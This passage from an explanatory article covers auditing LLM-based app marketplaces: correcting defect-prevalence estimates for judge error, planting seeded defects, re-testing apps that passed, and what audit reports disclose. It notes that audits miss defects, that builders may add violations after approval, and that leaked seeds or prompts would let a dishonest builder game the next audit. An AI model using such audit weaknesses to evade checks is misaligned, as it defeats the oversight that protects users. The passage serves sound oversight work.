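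Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. This avoids an impossible figure, but a platform that does the same should also publish the uncorrected result, or readers won't know that the assumptions may be wrong.

Specificity matters most when defects are rare. Suppose the 99% specificity comes from an audit of 1,000 apps known to be sound, ten of which it wrongly flagged. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the audit flags 2% of apps, those rates give estimated prevalences from 1.9% down to 0.2%. Edwards and colleagues' example, a survey of HIV among pregnant women, has the same weakness. The corrected prevalence was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about four-fifths of the variance came from a specificity estimate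 based on only 32 people without HIV.

Any bias in the seeds also biases the corrected prevalence estimate. If the audit flags 2% of apps and catches 80% of seeds but only 40% of real defects, the prevalence is about 2.6%, twice the first estimate.

Accuracy measured on one group of apps may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the formula, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When one judge marked answers to biology questions, its quality was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for those from Gemma 3 12B. In such a case, applying one model's correction to another can make the worse model look better. A platform should therefore measure its audit's accuracy separately for different types of app, and again after a change of base model.

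A low-quality judge also makes the corrected estimate much less certain, because the standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the judge's quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected estimate with a confidence interval and choosing the labelled examples to make that interval as short as possible. For rare defects, that will usually mean checking many more sound apps than defective ones.

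### Re-testing apps that passed

A platform can also take a random sample of the apps that passed the audit and examine them more thoroughly. An app in this sample, unlike a seed, can contain a defect that nobody at the platform imagined.

Suppose an audit of 100,000 apps confirms 1,000 as defective and passes 99,000. The platform re-tests 500 of the passed apps at random and finds two defective ones, or 0.4%. That implies the audit missed about 396 defective apps, so its false negative rate is 396/1,396, or about 28%. Reporting only the 0.4% would make the audit look far more reliable than it is.

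With only two defective apps in the sample, the false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 59%. Re-testing is even less precise when defects are as rare as in the running example. A random sample of 500 passed apps would have about a 61% chance of containing no defective app, and testing each app with 3,000 conversations would take 1.5 million conversations in total. The platform can improve its chance of finding defective apps by sampling borderline apps more heavily, such as those the judge almost flagged, and then reweighting the results.

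The second test should also use different prompts, a different judge and, where possible, a person who reads the app's files, because a test that uses the same methods as the first will miss many of the same defects. Even a thorough re-test misses some defects, so the estimate needs correcting. If the re-test catches 80% of the defective apps in the sample, the 0.4% estimate rises to 0.5%.

Two studies have re-tested voice apps that had already passed certification. Cheng and colleagues tested 755 published Alexa apps for children and found that 31 broke the rules and another 34 didn't work. They selected apps partly for having privacy policies or user ratings, so 31 in 755 isn't a reliable violation rate for all children's Alexa apps. Young, Liao and colleagues, in *SkillDetective*, used an automated tool and found violations in 6,079 of 54,055 Alexa apps (11%) and 175 of 5,583 Google ones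 (3%).

The tool collected fewer than nine text replies per app on average, so it would usually have missed rare failures. Neither study can give a false negative rate for certification, because the researchers didn't know how many rule-breaking apps the platforms had rejected. Some builders may also have added the violation after approval. To tell a missed defect from a new one, a platform needs to re-test the version it originally approved.

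### What an audit report should disclose

Suppose an audit of 100,000 apps finds one defective app, and the report gives only that result. If the audit catches 0.7% of defective apps, the result suggests there are about 140, but if it catches 90%, there may well be only one. The report needs to give readers enough information to tell these cases apart.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly criticizes claims that AI systems have discovered software vulnerabilities. It calls for successes to be reported with the totals behind them, including the number of candidates, confirmed findings and runs, and the cost of failed runs. An app audit report should include the following:

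| Figures to report | What they show |
|---|---|
| Apps in the marketplace, apps tested and how the auditor selected them | The chance that the audit tested a defective app |
| Conversations per app, with the number of turns, distinct situations and directed tests | Which triggers the tests could have reached |
| The kinds of failure and the failure rate that the audit was designed to catch | What a pass covers |
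| The judge's miss and false alarm rates, and the number of labelled replies behind them | How many failures it may have overlooked |
| Flags raised, confirmed, rejected and unresolved | How much reviewers discarded |
| Seeds planted and caught, by author and type of defect | The catch rate for known defects |
| Findings by each method and their overlap | A rough minimum for the number missed |
| Passed apps re-tested, how the auditor chose them, the method used and the defects found | The miss rate for defects nobody planted |
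| Dates and versions of the apps and base model | Whether the results still apply |

Each estimated rate needs a confidence interval and the counts behind it. The auditor can publish totals without revealing the test prompts or the seeds, which a dishonest builder could use to prepare for the next audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. It covers audits of AI companies, but the recommendation also suits a marketplace whose base model changes. The paper also proposes an official body to audit the auditors. For app marketplaces, such a body could write its own seeded defects and submit them without warning, so that a platform's published catch rate wouldn't depend entirely on defects the platform chose.
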